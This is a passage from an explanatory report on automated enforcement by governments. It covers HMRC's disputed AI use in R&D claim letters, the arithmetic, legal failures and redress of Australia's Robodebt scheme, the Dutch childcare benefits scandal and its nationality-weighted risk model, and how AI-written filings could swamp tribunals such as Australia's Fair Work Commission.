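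In Britain, the dispute has been over whether the tax authority, HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), must say if it uses AI. Thomas Elsbury, a specialist in tax relief for research and development, suspected that AI was helping to write HMRC's letters about claims. According to Ross Martin's *Court tells HMRC to disclose AI use in R&D claims*, the signs included American spellings, em dashes and letters that did not fit the details of the case. This is weak evidence, since people also use em dashes and a badly matched letter may come from a template. ACCA's *Landmark ruling goes against HMRC* reports that Elsbury also worried that staff might be putting confidential details into public chatbots, which is a serious concern because some claims describe defence technology.

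He filed a freedom of information request in December 2023. HMRC first confirmed that it held relevant information but refused to release it, arguing that releasing it could harm tax collection, according to SCL's *First Tier Tribunal considers FOI request regarding use of generative AI tools* (2025). It later would neither confirm nor deny that it held any. The Information Commissioner, who oversees such requests, backed HMRC in November 2024.

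Elsbury appealed and won in the summer of 2025. In *Thomas Elsbury v The Information Commissioner* (2025), the First-tier Tribunal found that the Commissioner's decision was legally wrong, or had weighed the public interest wrongly, or both. It gave HMRC 35 working days to comply. HMRC had to confirm whether it held the information, according to Out-Law's *AI freedom of information ruling sends warning to HMRC*. The tribunal ruled on disclosure, so its decision doesn't establish that AI wrote any of the letters.

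HMRC argued that disclosure would help people cheat, and the Commissioner agreed that even confirming or denying the use of AI could give fraudulent claimants useful clues. Tax authorities have good reason to keep some things secret. If the IRS revealed that it rarely audits expenses below a certain amount, some people would claim just under that amount. For this reason, the IRS does not let researchers publish which features of a return lead to an audit.

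As with the FDA's inspection scores, the argument for secrecy is much weaker for error rates and for the overall effect on different groups. Elzayn and colleagues saw confidential details of how the IRS selects audits and published the racial gap in audit rates without showing anyone how to avoid an audit. TIGTA blacked out parts of its description of the models but still told the public that the IRS could not show they worked better than the old methods. HMRC could likewise say whether its staff use a language model to write letters without revealing how it chooses which claims to check.

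## Australia's Robodebt and how it was corrected

Robodebt is the common name for a scheme that the Australian government ran from 2015 to 2019 to recover welfare payments it believed it had overpaid. The scheme used rule-based automation, with a formula that officials had chosen, rather than machine learning like the Dutch tax authority's model for childcare benefits.

The scheme is still good evidence about delegated enforcement because it left more to automation than regulators now leave to most of their AI tools. If someone did not answer a letter, or could not explain a difference between two records, the formula's output became a debt. Officials planned to take compliance officers out of most cases, according to extracts from the inquiry's report republished by Self-Employed Australia. The inquiry concluded that "removing the human element" was a key factor in the harm, as quoted in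 IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk*.

Anyone could check the formula with a calculator, but stopping the scheme still took more than four years. Correction could well take longer with a machine-learning model, whose errors are harder to trace. The inquiry gave a similar warning about "more sophisticated AI", according to Information Age's *Crude and cruel*. But Robodebt doesn't show how often AI models are wrong or how well officials check them.

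### How averaging created debts

In Australia, income support depends on what a person earns each fortnight. Recipients reported their earnings to the Department of Human Services, which paid the benefits. The department could also get pay figures from the tax office, but these typically covered a whole year.

The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), a report on officials involved in the scheme, describes the method. The software divided a person's yearly income by 26, the number of fortnights in a year, and compared the result with what the person had reported for each fortnight on benefit. Where the average was higher, the department asked the person to show that they had not under-reported. If they couldn't, the department worked out how much less benefit they would have received at the higher income and demanded that amount.

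Take someone who earns A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then loses the job and earns nothing for the other 13. While out of work, they receive a benefit of A$550 a fortnight and correctly report no earnings. Suppose the benefit falls by 60 cents for every dollar of income above A$150 a fortnight.

The tax record shows A$26,000 for the year, which averages A$1,000 a fortnight. At that income the benefit would fall by 0.6 × (1,000 − 150) = A$510, leaving A$40. The software therefore calculates an overpayment of A$510 in each of the 13 fortnights out of work, or A$6,630 in total, although the true debt is zero. The scheme could also add a 10% penalty, which here would be A$663.

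Suppose a second person earns A$1,000 in all 26 fortnights, draws the same benefit for 13 of them and reports no earnings. This person does owe A$6,630. But both people have A$26,000 on their tax records, so the department cannot use the yearly total to tell them apart. It would need payslips or bank statements showing when each was paid.

Averaging gives the right answer for people with steady pay. Peter Whiteford, a social security researcher at the Australian National University, said in ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken Robodebt debts* that the method assumed many recipients had stable earnings all year, and that experts had long known this was false. People often claim benefits because their work has stopped, so averaging was least reliable for the kind of people the department applied it to.

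Officials had used income averaging before Robodebt, but only in limited circumstances, and often after the recipient agreed that the average matched their real income. Under Robodebt, the department applied it automatically whenever someone did not provide acceptable evidence. The scheme went back to the 2010–11 tax year, so some people had to find payslips more than five years old. A mismatch between two records is a good reason to ask questions, but the department wrongly treated the lack of a good answer as proof of a debt.

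In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, the Federal Court judge Beach (2026) put the unlawful debts at A$1.763 billion or more, claimed from about 433,000 people, an average of about A$4,100 each. The government recovered about A$751 million from roughly 381,000 of them, an average of about A$2,000 each, partly by deducting money from their benefits, tax refunds and bank accounts. The Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* mentions more than 500,000 victims, perhaps because it also counts people who received letters but had no debt based on averaged income.

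Some people with unlawful debts did owe money. When officials recalculated some of the debts without averaging, they found that the person owed at least as much as the department had collected. But when the department demanded the money, it could not have known which debts were real.

### The legal advice that Cabinet did not see

The Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, asked its lawyers about the idea in late 2014. They answered that the law required officials to consider what a person actually earned or received each fortnight, and doubted that averaging complied. In February 2015 Human Services told ministers in a paper that Social Services thought the law would have to change.

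The proposal drafted for Cabinet by 3 March omitted the warning. It said that the scheme needed no legislation and would not change how officials assessed income, and it did not mention averaging. A Cabinet committee approved it on 25 March as part of a package that the government expected to save A$1.7 billion over five years, mostly through this scheme.

This account comes from the findings of the official inquiry, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), which Beach quotes at length. The lawyers had identified the central problem before the scheme started, but the proposal that Cabinet approved left out their advice, so it could not stop the scheme.

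Scott Morrison, then the social services minister and later prime minister, had seen both documents. The Royal Commission found that he allowed Cabinet to be misled because he did not ask why the need for new legislation had gone away. The National Anti-Corruption Commission later examined his conduct and found it was not corrupt.

### Complaints and the Ombudsman

Human Services piloted the scheme in 2015 and then expanded it. By the end of 2016 critics were saying publicly that calculating debts by averaging was inaccurate and possibly unlawful. In January 2017 the department paused the scheme to fix problems that recipients had experienced during the rollout, but it kept using averaging.

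The Royal Commission found that Alan Tudge, then the minister for human services, used information about welfare recipients in the media to distract from Robodebt's problems and discourage comment on them. It called this an abuse of his power.

The Commonwealth Ombudsman, an independent official who investigates complaints about government agencies, opened his own investigation. In April 2017 he concluded that the scheme was operating consistently with the law and government policy, and the scheme then resumed.

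This was partly because Social Services misled him. According to the Royal Commission, Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary there, met the Ombudsman's staff on 16 January 2017 and did not tell them about the 2014 legal advice. The department later gave them the advice, together with a new opinion that the Royal Commission considered wrong and the result of pressure on its author. The department also falsely claimed that the 2014 advice concerned an earlier, different version of the scheme, and withheld the original instructions to the lawyers, which would have disproved the claim.

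The deception only partly explains the Ombudsman's conclusion. His office had the 2014 advice by then and could have asked an outside lawyer whether averaging was legal. The fault in the arithmetic was also visible without any confidential documents. A second report, in April 2019, followed up his recommendations for improving the scheme but did not stop it either.

An Ombudsman can only recommend changes, so even a critical report might have had no effect. But the Ombudsman's favourable report was worse than no report, because the government could cite an independent investigation in the scheme's defence. The Royal Commission considered that the government should have abandoned or drastically revised the scheme in early 2017, but income averaging continued for more than two and a half years after that.

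### The tribunal rulings

People who disputed a debt could go to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which could reconsider the evidence and replace the department's decision with its own. Terry Carney, a law professor on the tribunal, rejected averaging as proof of a debt in his first Robodebt ruling, in March 2017. He later called it "a simple issue" in The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary*. Beach notes that numerous tribunal decisions rejected averaging.

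The department did not appeal against these rulings or apply them to other people. It could do this because a ruling at the tribunal's first level settled only that case, and the tribunal did not publish it, so lawyers for the next person with the same problem might never learn that someone had already won. An appeal would have gone to the tribunal's second level, which published its decisions.

The department therefore had little to lose by accepting defeat, which cost it about A$4,100 per case on average. A public ruling against averaging would have put the whole A$1.763 billion in doubt. By avoiding one, the department could keep using the method against most people, who never appealed.

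Crikey also blames wider government policy, which it says damaged the tribunal's independence and disabled a separate body that oversaw it. That may have weakened the tribunal, but Carney and others still reached the right answer. The larger problem was that nobody had to apply their answer to later cases.

### How the courts ended averaging

In early 2019, Madeleine Masterton challenged her debt in the Federal Court with help from Victoria Legal Aid. The department recalculated the debt and dropped it, which left the court with little to decide. Victoria Legal Aid then supported a second case by Deanna Amato, whose tax refund the department had taken to pay a debt calculated by income averaging.

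While this litigation was under way, the Solicitor-General, one of the government's most senior lawyers, advised it in September 2019 that aspects of averaging did not comply with social security law. In November the government announced that it would no longer raise debts solely from averaged income. On 27 November the Federal Court declared, with the government's agreement, that the demand for money from Amato was invalid, because an average alone could not show that she owed anything.

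The government stopped averaging before the Federal Court made its declaration, although the Prime Minister credited the court with ending the scheme in a 2023 statement. The prospect of a judgment probably did more to end the scheme than the judgment itself. A ruling would have applied to every averaged debt, so the department could no longer protect the scheme by dropping one person's debt at a time.

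Amato's success also depended on free legal help and her willingness to continue. A Federal Court case cost far more than the average debt, so few people would have paid for one themselves.

### Refunds and two settlements

In 2020 the government decided to cancel every debt based wholly or partly on averaging and refund what people had paid. The refunds did not compensate people for distress or for other losses, such as the cost of borrowing to pay a false debt.

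A class action, in which a few people sue on behalf of a large group, began on 19 November 2019. The claimants argued that the government had unjustly enriched itself and been negligent. In June 2021 the Federal Court approved a settlement of about A$112 million. At the time, the claimants' lawyers did not have many of the documents showing what officials had known about the legal problem.

Those documents came out through the Royal Commission, which a new government set up in August 2022. The Commission reported on 7 July 2023, more than three years after the government gave up averaging and too late to stop the scheme. Its main achievement was establishing how the scheme had lasted so long. According to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023), the Commission criticised the Ombudsman's office, the tribunal and two other oversight bodies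 for failing to hinder the scheme.

The documents also reopened the class action. In September 2024 two group members sought to appeal against the 2021 settlement, arguing that officials had known the scheme was unlawful or been recklessly indifferent to whether it was. Such conduct could amount to misfeasance in public office, a serious civil wrong. The two sides agreed a new settlement in 2025, and the Federal Court approved it on 23 June 2026.

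The government will pay up to A$548.5 million on top of the first settlement, including A$475 million in compensation. People who repaid money they did not owe can choose a fixed payment of A$1,750 without giving evidence of harm. They can also ask for an individual assessment, which may lead to a much larger payment. Close relatives and partners of someone who died can claim if a Robodebt contributed to the death and they developed a psychiatric illness as a result. Beach wrote that there were many documented cases of deaths connected to the debts.

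SBS reported about 125,000 registered claimants. After A$35 million is deducted for the company that funded part of the litigation, the compensation comes to roughly A$3,500 per claimant. In *New robodebt class action settlement*, updated in October 2026, Services Australia expects the fixed payments to go out by March 2027 and the individual payments to start in mid-2028, more than a decade after some people received their first letter.

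The two settlements could cost the government A$660.5 million in total, in addition to the refunds. Because the parties settled, no court has ruled at trial on whether officials committed misfeasance. Beach said the case for misfeasance was stronger from 2017, when the problems were well known.

### The corruption investigation

In a sealed chapter of its report, the Royal Commission referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC), which investigates corruption in the federal government. The NACC at first declined to investigate, saying the Royal Commission had already fully explored the issues, according to Monash Lens' *NACC investigation into Robodebt reveals public service corruption*.

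Hundreds of people complained about that decision. The official who oversees the body found it flawed because the commissioner in charge had a conflict of interest involving one of the six. A new investigation began in April 2025 under a deputy commissioner.

On 11 March 2026, the National Anti-Corruption Commission reported in *NACC publishes investigation report into Robodebt referrals* (2026) that two of the six people referred to it had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. It found that Mark Withnell, a general manager at Human Services, had intentionally misled Social Services officials while they were preparing the 2015 Cabinet proposal, and that Wilson had intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. The Commission found no corrupt conduct by the other four, including Morrison.

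The National Anti-Corruption Commission did not refer either official to prosecutors because it had relied partly on admissions that a criminal court could not use, and it judged the remaining evidence too weak to prove an offence beyond reasonable doubt. The two findings help to explain why legal advice and the Ombudsman failed as safeguards, but not why the tribunal did. The department knew about the tribunal's rulings and could keep averaging incomes without anyone being deceived.

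### Which recommendations have become law

The Australian Government accepted all 56 of the Royal Commission's numbered recommendations in November 2023, some only in principle. A year later it had fully implemented 28, according to *Update on Robodebt royal commission reforms* (Dreyfus, Gallagher and Shorten). The table covers the recommendations most relevant to automated decisions and to the safeguards that failed.

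| What the Royal Commission recommended | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Consider a consistent legal framework for automation in government services | Not law |
| Explain on departments' websites that they use automated decisions, and how these work | No general duty, but a narrower privacy rule starts on 10 December |
| Make business rules and algorithms available to independent experts | No general duty |
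| Consider a body to monitor and audit automated decisions | Not established |
| Require agencies to help the Ombudsman's investigations | Implemented, according to the National Anti-Corruption Commission |
| Publish first-level tribunal rulings on welfare that raise important points of law or policy | Law since October 2024 |
| Bring back the Administrative Review Council, which advised on how government makes decisions | Law since October 2024 |

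The government made the changes to the tribunal when it replaced it with the Administrative Review Tribunal. They address a weakness in the old system, because a ruling like Carney's should now be public and easier for others to use. But a department can still lose one case and continue with the next if nobody takes it to court.

Progress on automation itself has been much slower. The Royal Commission asked the government only to "consider" a legal framework and an audit body, so the government could accept both recommendations without promising to create either. The government consulted the public between November 2024 and January 2025 (Attorney-General's Department, *Automated Decision-Making Reform*, 2025). In July 2026 it announced that the Attorney-General would lead work on a framework (Pollock, *Govt to develop framework regulating the use of ADM within federal agencies*, 2026).

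Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, introduced a bill on 7 September 2026 to put both recommendations into law. The government is unlikely to support the bill because it is developing its own safeguards, according to an article on her website, *Push for path to appeal computer determined health care* (2026). Some caution is reasonable, because a law that treated every automatic pension calculation as strictly as an AI model would be hard to administer. But the government has had more than three years to act since the Royal Commission reported.

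For now, the Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Instructor Guidance Note—Automated decision making* (2026) tells officials preparing new laws that a computer system needs express legal authority to make an administrative decision. This guidance would have been of limited use against Robodebt, because the 2015 proposal claimed that the scheme needed no legislation.

Another recommendation would restore a six-year limit on recovering welfare debts, so that people would not have to find very old payslips. The government had not done this by March 2026, according to the Australian Greens' *Robodebt architects get away scot-free; dodgy welfare compliance and debt recovery continues*. The party also objects to a law the government introduced in 2025 to retrospectively legalise the collection of more than A$4 billion in other welfare debts.

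The privacy rule that Parliament passed in 2024, which starts on 10 December, is the closest thing to a new general law on automated decisions. It requires federal agencies and many companies to state in their privacy policies what kinds of personal information computer programs use in decisions that significantly affect people, and what kinds of decisions these are. Under such a rule, Human Services would have had to disclose that software used tax records to help decide who owed money, but not that the software divided a year's pay by 26.

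## The Dutch childcare benefits scandal and how it was corrected

In the years up to 2019, the Dutch tax authority demanded childcare benefit back from tens of thousands of parents who had done little or nothing wrong. Many fell deep into debt. The scandal had three separate causes, which accounts often merge into the claim that an algorithm accused these parents of fraud. Officials applied the law so strictly that a small error could cost a parent a whole year's benefit. Fraud investigators treated groups of parents as suspects. And from 2013, a self-learning risk model chose some of the applications that officials checked by hand, though unlike Robodebt's formula, it never calculated a debt.

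The Dutch childcare benefit covers part of the cost of registered childcare. About 583,000 households received it in 2020, according to *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*, a report by the Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens). The benefits office, then part of the tax authority, paid the benefit in advance, usually before anyone had checked the application, and reclaimed any excess later. Parents got their money quickly, but a family could spend thousands of euros in benefits on childcare and then have to repay all of it.

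### A whole year's benefit for a small error

Parents must pay part of the childcare bill themselves. The junior finance minister told parliament that, until the end of 2019, officials could stop the benefit and reclaim it if some information was missing or if a parent had left a small part of this contribution unpaid (Staatssecretaris van Financiën, 2022).

For example, a parent might have childcare costs of €12,000 a year and a benefit of €10,000. If she paid only €1,500 of the remaining €2,000, the childminder received €11,500. Under a proportionate rule, she would keep the benefit for the share of the bill that was paid, which is 10,000 × 11,500 / 12,000 = €9,583, and repay €417. Under the strict reading, she had not met the conditions for the benefit and had to repay all €10,000.

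This rule could be applied without software. It was most dangerous for parents on low incomes, because they receive the largest benefits and have the least money to repay them.

### Groups of parents as suspects

In one well-known fraud, a criminal group brought people from Bulgaria to the Netherlands, registered them at Dutch addresses and claimed benefits in their names. The case led the benefits office to focus even more on fighting organised fraud. In 2013 the tax authority set up a team to find "facilitators", people who organised false claims for others. The team often suspected the owners of childcare businesses.

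Tips came from the police, health services and other tax officials. Some were reasonable grounds for examining a business, such as a report that a childminder was looking after too many children. But the office then collected data on the parents who used the business, including their nationality, and drew up tables showing how many held each nationality. In two investigations it requested data on all applicants with a particular nationality. Parents could lose their benefit because of the agency they had chosen, even though they had no control over its records.

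Officials could also label a parent as having acted with intent or gross negligence, which could rule out a personal repayment plan. According to Eerste Kamer's *Resultaten van het onderzoek naar de gevolgen van de handmatige behandeling* (2024), the benefits office's study of its own files, any debt above a certain amount at times led directly to this label. Because the strict reading turned small errors into large debts, parents who had made only small errors could be labelled this way.

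### How the risk model worked

From April 2013 to November 2019, the model ran every month just before the office paid childcare and rent benefits. The office trained it on examples of correct and incorrect applications to produce a scorecard, which gave points for a few dozen indicators, such as the distance between the family's home and the childcare. The model added up the points for each application to give a risk score between 0 and 1. In principle, officials checked every application that scored above 0.8 and then the next highest, as time allowed. They skipped some high-scoring applications, such as those that had not changed or that someone had recently checked.

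If the model selected a new application, the parent got no money until an official had finished the check. A parent who had reported a change kept receiving the old amount in the meantime.

One of the model's indicators was whether the applicant was Dutch. Being a foreign national raised the risk score, although it couldn't lead to selection by itself. The model didn't use Dutch applicants' second nationalities, although fraud investigators looked them up. Nationality has some legal relevance, because foreign nationals must be living in the Netherlands lawfully to receive the benefit. But the model had no indicator for lawful residence. A French parent entitled to the benefit therefore got a higher risk score than an otherwise identical Dutch parent.

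Another indicator was the age of the applicant's citizen service number, which the office used to estimate how long they had lived in the country. Officiële bekendmakingen's *Analyse risicoclassificatiemodel Toeslagen*, a 2022 government analysis, compared the people selected for childcare checks with everyone who received the benefit.

| | Selected by the model | All recipients |
|---|---|---|
| Not Dutch | 21% | 4% |
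| Applicant's average yearly income | €14,948 | €38,485 |
| Has a partner | 23% | 86% |
| Median age of citizen service number | 2 years | 28 years |
| Average distance to childcare | 1.4 km | 0.8 km |

These shares imply that foreign nationals were about six times as likely to face a check as Dutch recipients. The analysis could not measure how much of this difference was due to the nationality indicator, because the model weighed its indicators together and the office kept changing them. People on low incomes receive larger benefits, so the office had some reason to check them more often.

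The tax authority removed the nationality indicator in October 2018, saying it no longer helped predict errors. Removing it seems to have made little difference. In one month of 2019, 21% of the 1,000 applicants with the highest scores were foreign nationals, compared with 4.5% of the others. Other indicators, such as income and the age of the citizen number, probably carried much of the same information. The racial gap in the American tax authority's audits also arose without any data on race.

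Officials who received a flagged file did not know why the model had selected it, so they could not go straight to the suspicious detail or judge whether the reason for suspicion was a good one. They had to search the application for problems, and under the strict reading almost any problem could be enough to stop the benefit.

### Did the model find errors?

The risk classification model appeared to perform well, judging by the recorded outcomes. *Data-analyse uitkomsten handmatige behandeling na selectie door het Risicoclassificatiemodel Toeslagen*, published by Officiële bekendmakingen in January 2024, covers 26,054 manual checks of childcare benefits selected by the model from 2014 to 2019. Officials stopped the benefit in 39% of them, reduced it in 24%, left it unchanged in 30% and raised it in 7%.

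But these outcomes don't show that 63% of the applications were seriously wrong. Officials sent 18,306 letters asking for evidence and received no evidence in 7,946 cases. If a parent doesn't fully answer, the law requires the office to send a reminder before it can stop the benefit. In 6,699 of the 10,181 cases where officials stopped the benefit, they had sent a first letter but no reminder. The model may have been good at finding parents who struggled with letters, as the American tax authority's selection of credit claims may be. If the office trained the model on these outcomes, the model would have learned to select more such parents.

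The office also misread a trend in the scores. It often claimed that risky applications were becoming rarer because risk selection deterred fraud. According to internal slides in Officiële bekendmakingen, the government's publication series, the fall came mostly from changes in the training examples. When analysts ran an older version of the model on the current applicants, it classified more applications as risky than the new version did. The office could have avoided some of the confusion by checking a random sample every year, which its 2022 analysis suggests for future models.

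### How much of the harm came from the model

The model selected 20,022 people for childcare checks between 2014 and 2019. By January 2024, the government had recognised 4,451 of them as victims of the scandal, at least provisionally. That is about a tenth of the 43,753 parents it had recognised by the end of 2025. The true share is probably somewhat higher, because the government will have recognised more of the selected people after January 2024.

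This figure shows that the model never selected most victims for a childcare check, at least in the years with usable records. It doesn't measure how many people the model harmed, because a parent selected for a routine check in 2016 may have already lost her benefit in a fraud investigation in 2012.

The office's 2024 study also compared what happened to parents after the model selected them with what happened to parents selected by a much simpler method, because they received a large benefit. Leaving aside a group chosen because they were already recognised victims, 146 of 500 parents selected by the model were later recognised as victims, compared with 145 of 500 in the other group. The study found no sign that officials treated the model's cases more harshly. The 29% in each group is not a rate for all parents, because the researchers chose files according to how the checks had ended.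 But the comparison suggests that the check itself, under the strict reading, harmed parents however the office had selected them.

Two outside professors validated the study's design and results, but the study did not assess whether the selection was fair. Even if officials are equally harsh to everyone they check, a group that the model selects six times as often still suffers far more. Officials also marked more of the childcare cases selected by the model for manual checks of any future change, 233 of 600 compared with 186 of 600.

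The model may have caused further harm through the fraud investigations, because the office shared the model's risk scores with the people who decided which tips to pursue. In December 2021 the junior minister told parliament that these investigations had not used the model, and her successor had to correct this in April 2022. The data protection authority had already described the practice in a public report in July 2020. The accountancy firm PwC later found that sharing the scores had not directly led officials to cut or stop benefits.

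### How the correction came about

The first complaints came from people who worked with the parents. In 2016 a childminding agency in Eindhoven discovered that the tax authority kept a spreadsheet of parents' second nationalities, according to Nextens, a Dutch tax publisher. A daycare centre in Almere complained after half its parents, nearly all of them of foreign origin, lost their benefit. The lawyer Eva González Pérez took up the cases of parents from the Eindhoven agency.

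Sandra Palmen, a legal adviser at the office, also warned in a March 2017 memo that it had acted wrongly in the Eindhoven case and should compensate the parents. Her managers did not follow this advice, and the public learned of the memo only in 2020. Palmen later became the junior minister responsible for compensating the victims.

In August 2017 the Dutch National Ombudsman concluded that the office had been disproportionately harsh. His Australian counterpart had cleared Robodebt four months earlier. Neither ombudsman can order an agency to act, and the strict reading continued in the Netherlands for another two years. The Dutch Ombudsman opened an investigation into the office's risk profiles in February 2018 and dropped it that December.

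The data protection authority received a tip about second nationalities in April 2017. In July the tax authority answered that it held no data on Dutch applicants' second nationalities and did not use nationality to choose whom to check. The data protection authority then asked for the documents that had gone to the Ombudsman, which showed that the second nationalities were still in the system. In April 2019 the head of the benefits office admitted that the 2017 answer had been wrong or incomplete.

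Journalists at the newspaper *Trouw* and the broadcaster RTL Nieuws brought the affair to wide public attention in 2018 and 2019. In parliament, Pieter Omtzigt and Renske Leijten kept asking for documents. Omtzigt belonged to a governing party, so he was harder to dismiss as an opponent looking for a scandal. An official advisory committee later concluded that the office had deliberately sought out the limits of enforcement and crossed them.

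The decisive legal change came on 23 October 2019, when the Council of State, whose judicial division is the highest court for benefit disputes, gave up the strict reading. It ruled that parents who had paid part of their childcare bill could be entitled to part of the benefit, and that the office could reclaim less than the full amount if full recovery would be disproportionate.

The model last ran in November 2019, and the office formally abandoned it in July 2020 because the model did not comply with privacy law. A privacy assessment is meant to identify risks while they can still be avoided, but the office adopted the one for this model only in March 2021, as a ministerial letter in Officiële bekendmakingen acknowledges.

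In July 2020 the data protection authority found three violations. The office had kept records of second nationalities it didn't need, and had used nationality unnecessarily both in the model and in its search for organised fraud. The authority judged both uses discriminatory. It fined the finance minister €2.75 million in 2021, and €3.7 million in 2022 for an illegal register of suspected fraudsters. The fines only moved money within the state, so the authority's findings probably mattered more.

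*Unprecedented Injustice*, a parliamentary committee's report published in December 2020, blamed ministers, the tax authority, the courts and parliament, which had passed the law. The cabinet resigned on 15 January 2021. By then officials had stopped using both the model and the strict reading of the law. Prime Minister Mark Rutte stayed on as caretaker and then led the next cabinet.

A full parliamentary inquiry reported in February 2024 that the model had no statistically relevant risk indicators and no correction for bias. It also found that the office had confused the risk of an error with the risk of fraud.

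### Why the courts upheld the strict reading

The law did not change between the harsh rulings and the 2019 ones, so the judges could have adopted the milder reading earlier. They had some reasons not to. The law said that a parent owed the amount of a recovery in full, and the Council of State took this as an order from parliament that left no room to consider whether the result was fair. Dutch courts also may not strike down an act of parliament for conflicting with the constitution, so a judge who believed the law required full recovery had few ways to avoid ordering it.

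The first step of this argument is weak, because the law could also mean that a parent must repay in full whatever she owes, which leaves open how much she owes. The 2020 committee concluded that the harsh practice did not necessarily follow from the law, and that the courts had helped to keep it going for years.

Once the highest court had taken a position, lower courts mostly followed it. This consistency normally protects people, since similar cases should end in similar ways, but here it spread the highest court's mistake to lower courts. In Robodebt, by contrast, correct tribunal rulings did not spread.

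Few parents went to court. The 26,054 childcare checks that followed selection by the model led to 1,619 formal objections and 206 court appeals, which took 292 days on average to decide. In the 600 model-selected childcare files that the office studied, 46 of the 67 applicants who objected or asked for a review succeeded, so many of the parents who did nothing might have won too.

Judges also heard the parents' cases one at a time, and the benefits office controlled most of the evidence. In a single case, a missing receipt looked like an ordinary mistake. Only someone with access to many files could see that all the parents at one childcare agency had lost their benefit at once. In November 2021 the Council of State's judicial division published a review of its own rulings. It acknowledged that it had kept to the strict reading of the law for too long, and apologised.

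### The €30,000 payment

In December 2020 the government promised every affected parent at least €30,000. Parents could apply until the end of 2023. Palmen (2026) reported in *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen* that 69,577 had done so. By the end of 2025, the government had recognised 43,753 as victims and paid at least €30,000 to 43,301 of them.

The scheme also calculates compensation for each parent. It awards 25% of the amount she wrongly lost for financial harm, plus €500 in distress compensation for every half-year her problems lasted. If the parent in the earlier example wrongly lost €10,000 and her problems lasted ten years, the calculation would give €2,500 for financial harm and €10,000 for distress. Adding the lost benefit brings the total to €22,500, which is below the minimum, so she would receive the minimum instead. About 61% of recognised parents received no more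 than €30,000 at this stage, and the average was about €40,400.

A flat payment spares parents from having to prove their losses to the agency that caused them, but it poorly matches what they actually lost. Someone who repaid €1,000 and had the problem fixed within a year gets the same €30,000 as someone who lost many times that. In July 2026 the State Secretary for Finance responded to press reports that some parents might have received too much (Staatssecretaris van Financiën, 2026). Other parents say they have received far too little, and they can claim for further damage.

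The payment was also large enough to attract people who had not been victims, so officials had to examine every application closely. They began with a quick test and followed it with a full assessment of what had happened in each year. About 14,740 parents who had not passed the quick test, a third of all recognised victims, were recognised at the full assessment. This suggests that the quick test was much too crude to decide claims on its own. But the full assessments took until the end of 2025, five years after the promise.

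The whole operation has a budget of €11.3 billion, according to government figures published by the Dutch Senate (Eerste Kamer, 2026). Payments after assessment come to about €1.8 billion, less than a sixth of the budget. The rest has to cover further damage, parents' debts, help from local councils, schemes for children and former partners, and administrative costs.

### Where the repair stands in late 2026

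Nearly all parents now know whether the government recognises them as victims, but many are still waiting for a final settlement. By the end of 2025, parents and other applicants had filed 19,903 objections to decisions under the various schemes, and officials had completed 11,200 of them. Nearly half of the completed objections ended without a formal decision, often through a settlement. Of those that received a formal decision, 37% succeeded at least partly.

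Parents with further damage can list their losses on a government website and get an offer after about a month, or they can go to a foundation set up by Princess Laurentien, which listens to each parent's story and works out an amount. The foundation takes about three times as long, yet four in five parents choose it, according to Dagblad010's *Vertraging dreigt bij toeslagenherstel, Palmen grijpt weer in* (2026). After the scandal, many may not want to submit another form to the state.

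The government wants to make an offer to every parent entitled to further compensation by the end of 2027. The foundation completes about 300 claims a month and would need to complete at least 675 to meet that deadline. According to Moinat's September questions to the junior minister, *De opnieuw opgelopen vertraging bij de hersteloperatie toeslagen* (2026), parents were waiting 180 days for the foundation to start on their claims. *Versnellingsmaatregelen afhandeling bezwaar en aanvullende schade* (1848.nl, 2026), an October ministerial letter to parliament, describes the 2027 target as under pressure.

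In October the government also sent parliament a bill that would set clearer steps and deadlines for the help parents get from local councils (Enneking, 2026, *Kabinet wil regels hersteloperatie toeslagenaffaire verduidelijken*). Parents living abroad would get this help on the same terms as parents in the Netherlands.

The least settled question is what the state owes the children. Some parents lost custody of their children, and the government had promised to review every such case. In September 2026 EenVandaag's *Woede bij ouders en kinderen toeslagenaffaire* (2026) reported that the review would not go ahead for now. On 25 November the district court in The Hague held the state liable for harm to the children of one affected parent. Van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti raised the ruling in parliament on 3 December in *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag* (2026). If other courts follow it,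 many more children could claim damages while their parents are still waiting for theirs.

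## When applicants and reviewers both use AI

When Dutch officials stopped paying parents a benefit, few of the parents objected, although in the files the benefits office later studied, most objections succeeded. Objecting takes time, some knowledge of the law and the confidence to argue with the state. AI chatbots make it easier. That would have helped those parents, but it also means regulators, tribunals and ombudsmen can receive more and longer cases than their staff have time to read.

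### How cheaper filing creates a backlog

*Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026) uses "agentic flooding" to mean that AI agents cause a surge in the number or complexity of requests, which strains a public service. In almost all the possible cases it found, people had a language model write the text and then submitted it themselves. Agents that navigate government websites on their own were not yet evident.

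People tend to file when they expect the gain to outweigh the effort. A £300 claim with a one-in-five chance of success is worth £60 on average. Few people would file it if it took a whole day, but many would if it took ten minutes. Something similar happened without AI in Boston, where reports rose by 33% when the city introduced an app for requesting municipal services.

Suppose a regulator receives 1,000 cases a month and can decide 1,050. Filings then rise by 40%, to 1,400, and the regulator adopts AI tools that raise its output by 20%, to 1,260. Most offices would consider that a success, but the backlog still grows by 140 cases a month. After a year, the backlog is 1,680 cases larger and a new case waits about 40 days longer.

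To keep pace, the body would need to raise its output by a third, from 1,050 cases to 1,400. If each case used to take 2 hours of staff time, it would have to take 1.5.

Longer filings make this harder. With a 20% gain in output, a case takes 1 hour and 40 minutes. If AI-written documents add 15 minutes of reading to each case, output falls to about 1,096 cases a month and the backlog grows by 304 a month, more than twice as fast as it would without the extra reading.

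### Australia's workplace tribunal

The Fair Work Commission handles disputes between Australian workers and employers. It received a little over 30,000 applications a year until about 2023, then 40,190 in 2023–24 and 44,075 in 2024–25, according to Dynamic Business. Its *General Manager statement* (2026) gives 44,039 for the first ten months of 2025–26, a pace of about 53,000 a year.

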